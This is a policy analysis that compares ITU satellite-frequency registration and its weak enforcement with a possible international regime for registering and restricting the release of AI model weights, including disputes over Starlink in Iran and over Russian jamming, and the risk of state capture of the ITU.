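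National regulators have the enforcement power that the ITU lacks. A satellite operator usually needs a country's permission to serve customers there, and the regulator can refuse an operator that ignores the register. Some regulators also set their own deadlines. Amazon's licence from the US Federal Communications Commission, for example, required the company to have half of its constellation in orbit by July 2026 or risk losing some of its spectrum rights.

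### Paper satellites

The register protects a claim from the day of filing, years before the satellite exists. This has encouraged "paper satellites", which exist only in a filing. A company may file for a system it expects to build and then fail to raise the money, or a state may file to hold an orbital position that it can rent out.

Tonga was the first famous case. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) traces the idea to Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, an organisation through which more than 125 governments shared satellites. Nilson had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. On 23 March 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen geostationary positions, almost 9 percent of the 180 that two-degree spacing between satellites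 then allowed. Filing was free, and Tonga did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite. Tongasat, a company whose largest shareholder was the king's daughter, planned to rent out each position for about $2 million a year.

Intelsat and several of its members protested that this was speculation. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six positions and drop the rest, but it soon added three more. With nine, it was the sixth-largest holder of geostationary positions, behind China and Japan. Some of the positions came into use. In 1993 Tongasat's partners moved an old Russian satellite into one, and van Fossen found that Tonga's entry into the market made communications cheaper. But the profits went mostly to the Tongan elite. Ten years later another ageing satellite arrived in a Tongan position, and Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted the suspicion that it was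 there only to stop the ITU from taking the position back.

Tonga broke no explicit rule, so ITU members had to write new ones. Since 1997 states have had to name the manufacturer and launch company for many kinds of satellites and give the dates of the contracts. The ITU has charged for filings since November 1998, but each state gets one free filing a year. The fees only recover the ITU's costs, because members rejected charges high enough to deter speculation.

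In 2009 the ITU asked members to clear unused entries out of the register. According to Galeriu, it removed 145 satellite networks and suspected another 325, which together made up about 45 percent of those it investigated.

The clean-up was hard partly because the ITU is reluctant to contradict a government. Iran reported that it was using an orbital position at 26 degrees east. The Radio Regulations Board, the elected panel that handles such disputes, had no proof that the satellite existed and had reason to think a series of other satellites had been filling in for it. The board still kept the entry and told Iran, France and Saudi Arabia to share the frequencies. ITU members did not define "bringing into use" for geostationary satellites until 2012. In 2015 they told ITU staff to question a state whenever reliable information contradicted its report.

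Filings have since grown far larger than Tonga's. On 21 September 2021 Rwanda, which had launched its first satellite two years before, filed for a constellation called Cinnamon-937. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) quotes the head of Rwanda's space agency, who said the aim was to secure the possibility of future launches. The headline figure is almost certainly an error. The article describes 26 shells of 12,960 satellites each and a single ring over the equator. If that ring holds 360 satellites, like every other plane in the design, the total is 337,320.

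*One million (paper) satellites*, published by Falle, Wright and colleagues in 2023, gives the same figure. They counted filings for constellations of ten or more satellites between 2017 and 2022 and found over 300 constellations totalling more than a million satellites, about 115 times the number operating at the time. States filed for over 900,000 of these after adopting the milestones, so the milestones did not appear to deter them. Press reports linked Rwanda's filing to E-Space, a company registered in France. In 2023 the French government filed for 116,640 satellites for the same company, and Rwanda's plan shrank.

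Companies also choose which country files for them. Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX, and in October 2023 Space Intel Report found the company filing through Tonga for a network of 29,988 satellites. Falle and colleagues warn that lenient countries could become flags of convenience, like the countries that register ships and barely inspect them. They do not accuse Rwanda or Tonga's neighbours of bad faith, since filing for others is one of the few ways a small country can enter the space industry.

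China's filings of December 2025 were its largest ever. *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026) reports that they cover about 14 constellations and more than 200,000 satellites. Two of the constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 193,428 of these, with 96,714 each, and CGTN (2026) reported that the same research institute is behind both. Cameron Hill's *No more room in space?* put the total at 203,000 and noted that the institute was only registered in China on 30 December and has no website. In June, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) gave a higher number, which may be a running total.

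Cheng and Ma, writing for Chinese state media, stress that the filings must still pass technical review and meet the milestones. If the milestones apply to all the bands involved, each of the two big constellations needs one satellite by the end of 2032 and 9,672 by the end of 2034. Estimates of the number of Chinese satellites now in orbit range from 1,300 to 1,900. But China would lose little by missing the 2034 milestone. If it had launched 1,000 satellites for CTC-1 by then, the entry would shrink to 10,000, still ten times the number in orbit. For the nine years before, everyone who filed later in the same bands would have had to take all 96,714 into account.

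The ITU's members can change these rules at each conference without negotiating a new treaty, which Falle and colleagues consider an unusual strength. They suggest higher fees for large filings, limits on the size of constellations, or deposits that operators get back when they remove their satellites from orbit. But members took seven years after Tonga's claim to require evidence of a contract, and 29 years to require that constellations actually exist. Filings are also piling up, and in spring 2026 the Council set aside part of more than 11 million Swiss francs in savings to help clear the backlog (ITU, 2026).

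### The equatorial claim and the reserved shares

A first-come, first-served rule favours countries that can already build satellites, and poorer states objected early. Eight equatorial countries met in Bogotá in 1976 and declared that the geostationary orbit above them was their territory. They argued in the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976, reproduced by JAXA) that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity. It was therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space, which no state may own under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above Colombia or Kenya would need that country's permission. They proposed to treat the parts of the orbit above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind.

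The legal argument was weak, since gravity also keeps every other satellite in orbit, and the countries with satellites never accepted it. Colombia was still asserting the claim at the 2015 radio conference, where 17 states, including the United States, Germany and Japan, formally answered that the conference could not recognise it, according to the ITU. But the equatorial states also complained that it was unfair for rich countries to divide up the orbit by occupying it while the treaty forbade anyone to own it.

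That complaint had more effect. Article 44 of the ITU Constitution now calls for equitable access to orbits and frequencies, taking into account "the special needs of the developing countries". Members also reserved certain bands for advance planning, beginning with satellite broadcasting in 1977. In the planned band for general satellite links, every country has a reserved orbital position and 800 megahertz in each direction, enough to cover its own territory. It keeps this share whether or not it builds a satellite. If a country starts the process of using its share but misses the deadline, the share goes back into the plan. A new member state can request a share, and the ITU handles that request ahead of other filings.

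A country can hold rights to an orbital position that has become unusable. At the 2023 radio conference, members allowed 41 countries to acquire new positions for satellite broadcasting because their old ones had become unusable, partly due to interference from other networks, according to Critical Communications Review (2023). Those countries had held their rights for years while others launched satellites nearby.

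Countries that want guaranteed access to frontier models could cite the planned bands as a precedent. A rule might require any developer with a registered hosted model to set aside some capacity for every member state. But members could divide the orbit without taking anything a company had built, whereas a model belongs to its developer, whose government would have to agree to the requirement. Equal shares would also work badly, because 800 megahertz can serve a small country or a large one, while the same amount of computing would give each person in Tuvalu over 100,000 times as much as each person in India. The share would also have to apply to each developer's newest model, since a named model would soon be out of date.

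### A model register run by the same steps

This example applies the satellite procedure to an invented model. A company in country A wants to offer the model as a hosted service in March 2028 and publish the weights later. The example assumes that members have already agreed, as they do for frequency bands, which capabilities and forms of distribution need an entry in the register. The two four-month periods come from the satellite timetable, and the last two periods are guesses.

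| Date | Satellite step | What would happen with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Filing | Country A submits the model's name, test results, safeguards, hosts and planned form of distribution |
| 1 July 2028 | Publication after four months | ITU staff check that the filing is complete and list the states that the model may affect |
| 1 November 2028 | End of the four-month comment period | States object or count as unaffected |
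| 1 February 2029 | End of coordination | Country A and the objectors settle on conditions or fail to agree |
| 1 April 2029 | Entry in the register | The company may release the model on the recorded terms |
| 1 March 2035 | Seven-year limit | The entry lapses if the company has still not released the model |

Three kinds of state might object. Country B fears that attackers will use the model against old software in its hospitals. Under the satellite rules, it would have to support its objection with technical data, which it could get only by testing the model. Country C has a rival developer that filed first, and would like to use that priority to delay the new model, though the only harm to the old model would be lost customers. Country D objects because the company doesn't plan to offer the service there.

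A deal with B is fairly easy to imagine. The company could give the model to B's hospitals and their software suppliers two months before anyone else, so they can fix the flaws it finds. Dealing with C's objection would require a rule that excludes commercial complaints, and dealing with D's would require something like the reserved shares.

If talks failed, A could still record the model under the satellite rules by promising to stop any harm that resulted. A company that hosts its own model could keep that promise by shutting it off, much as an operator can switch off a transmitter, but nobody could keep it once the weights were public. In the planned satellite bands, a stricter rule requires a state to get explicit agreement from every country whose territory its service will cover. Open weights reach every country, so the company would need consent from all of them, and a single refusal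 would stop publication.

This timetable is too slow for AI models. The whole procedure takes 13 months, and the ITU estimates that even satellite systems that skip coordination need nine months to a year. Developers have recently released about one leading model every two months, so about six others would appear before the company could launch, and open-weight models would probably have caught up. If the staff, the objectors and the negotiators each had two weeks and the final check took one, the process would last seven weeks, which a developer might tolerate. But few governments can evaluate a frontier model in two weeks, and those that could not would be treated as unaffected by default.

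The seven-year limit gives a company time to build and launch a satellite, but an AI model is ready or nearly ready when its developer files. At the present pace, about 42 leading models would succeed one another in seven years. OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, after holding it back for nine months for fear of misuse. If it had filed that month, its deadline for releasing the model would have come in November 2026, when GPT-2 was no use to an attacker. A model register would need entries that lapse within months, or that end when freely available models can do the same things.

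There would also be no point in filing for a model that does not exist, because places in the queue would not be scarce. Developers would more likely try to make a model look smaller than it is. The ITU has found that some satellite operators split one constellation into several filings because the parts meet limits on radio power that the whole would exceed. A developer could likewise file a base model and its tools separately, with each below the threshold for hacking ability, and let users combine them. It could also have a lenient country file for it.

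### Where the comparison breaks

Because frequencies are scarce in any given place, the register is valuable to those in it, as it keeps others off their channels. Models are not scarce in this way, since existing users' copies of open weights run just as well after another company downloads them. Registering a model would therefore give its owner no protection, and a developer would see it only as a burden.

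In the earlier example, operator B moved to another channel because using A's would have earned it nothing. Now suppose A and B are developers. A has registered its model, and B must decide whether to release its own without permission. B earns nothing if it holds the model back and perhaps 8 if it releases it, while the competition cuts A's earnings from 10 to 8. B will release the model unless an outside penalty deters it. Governments could impose one through the cloud companies that host the largest models, as regulators can refuse permission to a satellite, but they could not do this for models that customers can run on their own machines.

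Use of a model is also hard to detect. Anyone with a suitable antenna can check whether a satellite is transmitting on the wrong frequency, whereas a company running copied weights on a private server emits no comparable signal. Other states could check that a public service matched its entry in the register, but they would have to take the developer's word for how many copies existed and who held them. The ITU has had trouble establishing whether a government had a satellite at a known orbital position, and a copy of a model's weights is far harder to find.

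The victims also differ. Radio interference mostly harms other operators, which have their own entries in the register and governments that represent them at the ITU. Harm from a model often falls on people who neither make models nor use them. If a criminal in one country uses open weights from country A to shut down a hospital in country B, the hospital may never learn which model was involved. Even if it did, B would have little to bargain with. The developer in A would lose nothing by ignoring B's complaint, whereas a satellite operator that ignores a neighbour's complaint risks losing its own signal.

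## Detecting and answering breaches

The Radio Regulations are binding, but the ITU cannot punish a state for breaking them. Its members left enforcement to one another, with a complaints procedure and an elected board that can say which state is in the wrong. If the ITU in its present form administered a rule on model distribution, the rule would be enforced in the same way, so it matters how states have responded to this arrangement.

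### From a complaint to the Radio Regulations Board

The most common complaint concerns harmful interference, a signal that seriously degrades or blocks a service operating under the regulations. The victim's government tries to locate the source and sends a standard report to the government responsible for the transmitter. That government must acknowledge the report and cooperate. If the interference continues, the complaining government can ask for help from the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU office that keeps the frequency register. Bureau staff forward the evidence, send reminders and arrange meetings. They received 460 communications about interference and other infringements in one reporting period, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

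Cases that the Bureau cannot settle go to the Radio Regulations Board. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects its twelve members, who serve as individuals and must stay out of decisions about their own countries. They meet for about a week three times a year. They can find that a state has broken the rules, urge it to stop and, under a resolution that governments revised in 2022, publish the case on the ITU's website. A state that disagrees can take the matter to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, due in autumn 2027, where governments can clarify or rewrite the rule. Neither the Board nor the conference can fine a state, and although a state can lose its ITU vote for not paying its dues, it cannot lose it for causing interference.

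The Board's one power with direct effect is to delete entries from the register. The ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records that in November 2025 the Board ordered two Mexican satellite networks deleted because Mexico had not answered a request for proof that they were operating, or two reminders. A Chinese network was likewise deleted in July 2026. But the Board can do this only when a state cannot show that it is using the entry, so this power does not reach a working satellite whose operator breaks the rules.

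### What states kept for themselves

Article 48 of the ITU Constitution leaves members "entire freedom" over their military radio installations. The installations must avoid harmful interference only "so far as possible", and the armed forces decide what is possible. Governments would almost certainly demand the same freedom for models that their armed forces use, and a state could then call a data centre military to avoid scrutiny.

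Articles 34 and 35 let each state judge for itself when private communications look dangerous enough to cut off. A state may also suspend international services altogether, provided it notifies the other members through the Secretary-General. These articles would help a government that wanted to block a foreign model, but they also help governments justify shutting down the internet during protests.

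States can take disputes about the treaties to arbitration under Article 56, but arbitration is compulsory only between states that have joined the separate protocol. States have rarely, if ever, used arbitration. In practice, a complainant usually gets no further answer after the Board's opinion until the next conference.

### Iran as the accused

After Iran's disputed 2009 presidential election, interference began to hit satellites that the European operator Eutelsat used to carry the BBC's Persian television channel. France, which files with the ITU on Eutelsat's behalf, traced the signals to Iran and complained. In March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find the source and eliminate it as a matter of the highest priority.

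The jamming eased at times but returned, heavily in autumn 2012. Earlier that year, the radio conference had tightened the rules by requiring a state that learned of an infringement by a station under its jurisdiction to take the necessary action, as well as establish the facts as before.

Iran then faced other forms of pressure. Eutelsat dropped Iran's state channels in October 2012, citing European sanctions, and the United States imposed sanctions on the Iranian state broadcaster in early 2013. The United States waived those sanctions a year later, after Iran committed to preventing harmful satellite interference from its territory. The Board's finding had made it harder for Iran to deny responsibility, but Iran seems to have made a firm commitment only once the jamming had consequences for it.

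### Iran as the accuser

Customers of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connect through a small dish, or terminal. People have smuggled many of these terminals into Iran, which has not licensed the service. Under Resolution 22 of the radio conference, a state that files for a satellite system must, as far as practicable, limit the system's terminals to countries that have authorised them. If another government cannot stop unauthorised terminals on its own, the filing state must cooperate with it "to the maximum extent possible". Norway filed for Starlink's main system, and the United States later became responsible for some of its frequencies too.

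The Board took up Iran's complaint in March 2023. That October it asked the American and Norwegian governments to act immediately to disable Starlink terminals in Iran (de Selding, *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*). Two years later Norway was still unwilling to make SpaceX comply, because it saw no explicit requirement to do so. The Board pointed out that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, so it clearly could find terminals and switch them off. The Board then ordered the case to be published online. Outsiders can read its decision but not Iran's complaint, because the ITU's *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is open only to registered users.

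In early 2026 Iran alleged that the terminals had contributed to "terrorist operations", sent new measurements and asked the Board to start suspending the operator's frequency rights. At its March meeting the Board concluded that Norway had not complied with its obligations, but that the Board itself had no authority to suspend the frequencies. One member, E.Y. Fianko, said that the Board had exhausted its tools, had no enforcement mandate and must now report the matter to the 2027 conference. By July, when the case was 40 months old, neither Norway nor the United States had replied, and the Board recorded that there had been no progress since 2023, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

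The American government argued that the Board had overstepped its mandate, because member states had deliberately drafted the rules narrowly. This is a reasonable argument. Some states have proposed amending Resolution 22 in 2027 to spell out what a filing state must do, which suggests the present text is not entirely clear. The American submission also described the protests in Iran and the Iranian government's internet shutdown, and many people would think it right to keep Iranians connected. Meanwhile, Iran was reportedly jamming Starlink reception inside its own territory. An ITU official told the Board that, strictly speaking, international law did not prohibit this.

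This dispute is the closest in the ITU's files to one over a hosted AI model. A company abroad was serving people whose government had not allowed it, and the company could cut off any of them remotely. The Board had a binding text, evidence that the service was in use and proof that the cutoff worked, but it still could not get the two governments to have the company cut those users off.

### Interference from Russia

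In spring 2024 several European governments complained that signals from Russia were disrupting their satellites. Some viewers of the children's channel BabyTV had seen Russian patriotic footage instead of cartoons. At meetings that the Bureau arranged in October 2025, it emerged that the interference with French and Swedish satellites came from Russian military installations. These stations were not in the register, and Russia could not share their details because they were military.

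The Board answered that it could still consider the case, since even military stations must try to avoid interference. It again strongly urged Russia to stop. However, it held back an already drafted web page about the case because the governments were talking. Russia had offered to reduce the effect on the French and Swedish satellites.

The results were mixed. By March 2026 France had reported no interference since March 2025, and Luxembourg said its case had ended, though Russia had not answered Luxembourg's request for a contact point. Sweden got a contact point, which acknowledged its complaints promptly, but the interference with its Astra 4A satellite was continuing on 20 March. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Board, since a military may stop jamming for its own reasons.

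The interference with satellite navigation is more dangerous because aircraft and ships rely on those signals. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 until the airport had a landing approach that did not need GPS. In November 2025 the Board again told the Bureau to urge Russia to stop interference affecting Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania. The following July Lithuania reported that jamming and false navigation signals were continuing, that mobile networks near Kaliningrad were also affected, and that Russia had not replied.

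Russia also complains that stations in Ukraine have deliberately disrupted its Yamal satellites since March 2022. Ukraine answered in 2025 that the reports were too vague and mostly out of date. The Board urged Ukraine in July 2026 to comply with the rules. Bureau staff had already told the Board that they did not expect much of a response from a country at war.

### Where pressure has worked

Defenders of the ITU can point to several cases that ended without a penalty. In July 2025, for example, Israel met Jordan and Egypt about its interference with satellite navigation and agreed to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the ITU had received no further complaints.

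France had a similar success with Iraq. Someone there was using spare capacity on a Eutelsat satellite to relay pirate transmissions. The French authorities located the source and wrote to Iraq, which did not reply, so France took the case to the Board. The signal stopped on 27 February 2026, after the Iraqi authorities acted and before the Board met.

Britain has complained for years that signals from China drown out BBC shortwave broadcasts. China monitored one of the frequencies and said it could hear only the BBC. Britain began daily checks of that frequency on 26 March 2026, while the Board was in session, and had found no interference by the July meeting. China never accepted responsibility, but a state may find it easier to stop interfering if it can do so quietly and save face.

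Italy shows how far pressure can move a government when complying would hurt its own voters. Italian FM stations have disturbed listeners in neighbouring countries for some 20 years, and Croatia alone has sent about 11,700 reports. Station owners defeated Italy's regulator in court, and a plan to pay them to give up their licences failed. Italy sent the European Commission an action plan only after the Commission opened legal proceedings that could end in heavy fines. Board member Chantal Beaumier called it regrettable that a serious plan had needed the Commission's pressure. Even so, by July 2026 neighbours were reporting new interference, and France said that Italy had suspended bilateral talks because of the Commission's case.

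Pressure has thus worked best where the offender gained little from the breach or was not the government itself. That gives some hope for a rule on distributing models. A government embarrassed to find a local cloud company hosting a stolen model might well close the service after one letter, but it would have less reason to give up a model that its own ministries or armed forces valued.

### What enforcing a distribution rule would need

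An enforcer would have to know when model weights had been transferred, find the machines running them, and stop their use. The first two tasks are much harder for AI models than for radio.

A transfer of model weights is easy to miss. Stored at four bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer the file in 19 minutes, and encryption would make it look like any other large upload. Outsiders are therefore most likely to learn of a secret transfer from the developer's own logs, an employee or an intelligence service.

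Finding the machines is no easier. A single server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, more than enough to hold the file. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which satellites can photograph and power companies know about, but a private copy can run on a few racks in somebody else's building. A service open to the public is easier to check. Investigators can send it questions and compare its answers with those of a known model. Some developers also train a model to give a secret response to a particular prompt, which investigators can test for, though further training can make both signs less clear.

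Once a model's weights are public, no authority can fully stop their use. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept passing them on. Pressuring hosting companies would not stop people from running copies on their own servers.

A national export-control agency has far more to work with than the ITU's Board, though neither can complete the last task in this table.

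| Task | National export-control agency | Radio Regulations Board, if members gave it the job |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that weights have moved | Require licences, demand company records, question staff | Read what governments choose to report |
| Find the machines | Investigate at home; ask for permission to visit sites abroad | Ask the host government |
| Stop a company's use | Order it to stop, fine or prosecute it, cut foreign firms off from chips and software | Urge its government to act |
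| Withdraw published weights | Order websites under its jurisdiction to remove copies | Publish a finding |

The American agency could threaten prison as well as fines, which is one reason Anthropic shut off its models within hours in June. But it mostly has power over companies with something to lose in the United States. It would also struggle to control open weights, because American export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public. A rival government would hardly accept the agency's judgment as impartial, and would find an international board's finding more credible.

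### A state hosts a restricted model

Suppose a model's weights leak from a licensed host, and country B's state cloud company starts running them for B's ministries. Country A, where the developer is based, learns of this from a former employee on 1 March 2027. The ITU could take the following steps under its present powers.

1. The Secretary-General could pass on A's protest and offer the two sides a meeting in Geneva. B would owe no explanation, because no ITU treaty restricts the hosting of models.
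2. The Bureau could receive a report from A, but its staff would have nothing to investigate without a frequency or a radio service that had suffered interference.
3. The Board would almost certainly declare the complaint outside its mandate. It did so in July 2026 with two Iranian submissions, one about the content of the television channel Iran International and one about war damage to Iran's telecommunications network.
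4. The Council could discuss the matter at its yearly session and ask for a report, if enough of its 48 members agreed.
5. If A's allies suspended services with B, the ITU would circulate their notices. This could keep foreigners from using the model, but B's ministries would carry on.
6. The Plenipotentiary Conference could pass a resolution criticising the practice in 2030.

Suppose instead that members had already written a treaty on models and copied the radio procedure into it. B would have to answer A's complaint, and the Board could rule that B was in breach. The Board has tentatively scheduled meetings for 24 May to 1 June and 20 to 24 September 2027. If B asked for more time in May, as governments often do, the finding would come in September, more than six months after the complaint. Open-weight models tend to match restricted ones within three to ten months, so by then B might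 be able to legally download a model that is just as good. B could also say in its first reply that the servers belonged to its army.

Even so, the ruling might be useful. Other governments could cite it when they refused to sell chips or maintenance to B, and cloud companies that worked with B would have to justify that work to their customers. But those governments and customers would do the enforcing, and A could ask them for help without a ruling.

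### A company publishes forbidden weights

If a company in country C published weights that a new international rule forbade, an early downloader would have a complete copy in 19 minutes at the speed in the earlier example, and people would soon be sharing copies among themselves. The ITU deals with governments, so its first step would be a letter to C, which could order the company to take the file down. The ITU could not give that order itself.

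Next, the Secretary-General could probably send every member a notice identifying the file by its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the file's contents. Hosting companies could then search for exact copies, and each government could decide whether to block the download under Article 34. Sending this notice is the most useful thing the ITU could do, but a national cyber agency could do it faster. The search is also easy to evade, because changing one of the file's 2.8 trillion numbers produces a different hash.

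If the company was a Sector Member, C's government could end its membership, and the company would lose its place in technical meetings. Under today's treaties the Board would have no role. Under a model treaty it could find, some months later, that C had failed to control its company. None of this would bring the weights back, so the purpose of acting would be to deter other companies. To do that, the penalty would have to outweigh the commercial gains from publishing, and criticism on the ITU's website would fall far short.

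A rule against publishing therefore has to stop a model before it is published. C would have to require a permit, check that its companies were not uploading files without one, and be ready to punish any that did. The ITU could help by keeping a list of the releases governments had approved, which hosting companies could consult. The rule would still depend on C wanting to enforce it, and the companies most likely to publish are in China, whose government has been promoting open models abroad.

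### What inspectors would add

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The ITU has nothing comparable. Its Bureau can ask a government whether a satellite exists and check public tracking data, but it cannot send anyone to inspect a ground station.

Inspection also has limits, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) shows by comparing five security agreements. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The agency's inspectors then found violations, and years of sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran gradually reduced its compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has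 no inspectors, and its members learned of a large Soviet weapons programme only when defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any agreement on advanced AI will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

Inspectors would be most useful at the large data centres where AI models are trained, because they could check what a developer was building before it had anything to distribute. They would be much less useful once a model's file had been copied. Members would have to give the ITU these powers in a new treaty, and governments that would not explain a military transmitter to the Bureau are unlikely to open their data centres to it. Even the atomic agency cannot impose penalties and relies on the Security Council, where the two countries with the most advanced models, the United States and China, each have a veto.

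## Resisting capture by states and companies

If members gave the ITU power over model releases, governments and developers would have strong reasons to try to influence its decisions, whereas they would gain little by capturing a board that could only publish its findings. They could work through its elected officials, the groups that draft its standards, its staff funding, or the companies that attend its meetings.

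### What elected officials control

According to the ITU's guide to the process, the Plenipotentiary Conference elects a Secretary-General, a deputy and the directors of the union's three technical bureaus. Each can serve up to two terms in the same post. The Secretary-General manages the staff, prepares the budget, speaks for the union and convenes advisory bodies, but has no vote on treaties or standards. Because the members elect the directors, the Secretary-General cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome decision. If the ITU ran a model register the way it runs the satellite register, the director whose staff checked the applications would probably matter more than the Secretary-General.

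Zhao Houlin of China was ITU Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. He had already spent eight years as deputy (ITU, 2014), after two terms leading the standardization bureau. He ran unopposed in 2014 and 2018. His critics objected mostly to how he used the position in public. According to 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker*, he accused the United States of a "loser's attitude" for keeping Huawei equipment out of 5G networks on security grounds.

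Article 27 of the ITU Constitution forbids officials to take instructions from any government. The Huawei remark doesn't prove that Zhao took any, but the head of a UN agency should not defend a company from his own country against another member's security policy. There is less evidence that his position changed the ITU's decisions. China's New IP proposal failed in 2020, during his second term, because Western governments opposed it in the study groups, where he had no vote.

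In the 2022 election for ITU secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25, according to the ITU's official results. ITIF, an American technology advocacy group, took the margin as a sign that few states supported the Russian and Chinese vision for the internet in *US defeats Russia in a battle to control the future* (2022).

Other results from the same conference suggest that members were mainly rejecting Russia, which had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. Russia lost its Council seat with 73 votes. China kept its seat with 135, the fewest of the 13 winners in its region. China's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board also won, with 123 votes, while Russia's lost with 57.

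Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as ITU secretary-general in Doha on 12 November 2026, with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The United States sponsored her candidacy and she had no challenger, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for American policy.

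The election for deputy secretary-general went to a third round (The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round*, 2026), and Adel Darwish of Bahrain won. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as director of the development bureau. Seizo Onoe of Japan will continue to direct the standardization bureau, and Eric Fournier of France will direct the radiocommunication bureau.

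*ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that democracies now control the ITU's leadership. Alexander is a former American official who managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN. The description does not quite fit Bahrain, a monarchy. The Chinese government would more likely notice that all five winners of the top posts come from the United States or its military partners: France and Estonia belong to NATO, Japan has a defence treaty with the United States, and Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. No African won a top post. China and the United States both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board.

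### Who leads the working groups

ITU staff do not write standards, so anyone who wanted to skew a test for AI models would do better to start in the study groups. According to Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, a study group's chair keeps order, rules on motions, can suspend a meeting and authorises a vote only as a last resort. Members nominate candidates, and the standardization assembly appoints the chairs, considering competence and geographical balance. Below the chairs, officials called rapporteurs lead the drafting on each topic.

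SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow Chinese standardization, has published counts of these posts in the ITU's standardization sector.

| Post | 2001–2004 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs from American bodies | 22 | 5 |
| Chairs and vice-chairs from Chinese bodies | 1 | 25 |
| Rapporteurs from American bodies | 60 | 16 |
| Rapporteurs from Chinese bodies | 3 | 89 |

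SESEC took the figures from Chinese media, and its text wrongly lists a Chinese research institute as Japanese, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The ITU's own list for 2001–2004 does show Americans chairing at least three study groups. By SESEC's count, representatives from China (29 percent), South Korea (13 percent) and Japan (8 percent) later held half of the 317 rapporteur posts, while Americans held 5 percent and Germans 4 percent.

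The same three countries were already prominent in 2014. CircleID's *The East Asia Telecommunication Union* (2014) reported that they supplied 90 percent of the written contributions to a meeting of the ITU's security study group, and more than half of the participants. It said their delegates routinely sent proposals to drafting groups they led, which then handed the work back to them. This evidence is a critic's account of one meeting. Japan and South Korea are also American allies whose companies compete with Chinese ones, so the three could easily disagree over a test that decided which models may be sold.

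Study Group 21, whose members wrote the ITU's benchmark for AI models, F.748.44, has a similar mix of officers. The ITU lists employees of China Telecom, the Japanese company OKI, the South Korean institute ETRI and Nokia among the leaders of the group's working parties. It also lists a vice-chair from CAICT, the Chinese institute behind the testing system based on that benchmark. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU launched a focus group on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) in July 2026, and that its leadership is also Chinese.

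The ITU is unusual in this respect. Baron and Kanevskaia studied three other organisations: 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the IEEE group that writes the Wi-Fi standards. Westerners were still a large majority of attendees, and the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees. But Huawei sent more people to each organisation than any other company did. Since experience in standards work is the best predictor of becoming a chair, its employees will probably hold more of those posts in future.

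Western companies have mostly taken their work to these other organisations, leaving the ITU's study groups to the participants who remain. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's security study group, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Taddei said of the Chinese that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves." Americans have been more careful to keep their place in the ITU's radio sector, where members make binding rules. SESEC found that the United States held the most leadership posts in that sector's working parties, with China second.

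### Whether volume becomes standards

In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, Wouters cites an estimate that Huawei had made about 2,000 proposals to ITU study groups on subjects such as 5G, cybersecurity and AI. This number is a better measure of Huawei's effort than of its success, since a company can submit many proposals on one draft and members can ignore them all.

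Chinese proposals have done best on subjects that attracted few rivals, such as facial recognition and financial uses of blockchain (a shared digital ledger). In September 2020, members approved standards for financial blockchains written by China's central bank, CAICT and Huawei. New IP, which European governments opposed, failed.

A test for frontier models would attract at least as much opposition as New IP. Chinese participants could probably write most of a benchmark that few others cared about, as with F.748.44, but an American or European objection would block one with legal consequences. China could block an American draft in the same way. A binding test is therefore more likely to stall than to come out openly biased.

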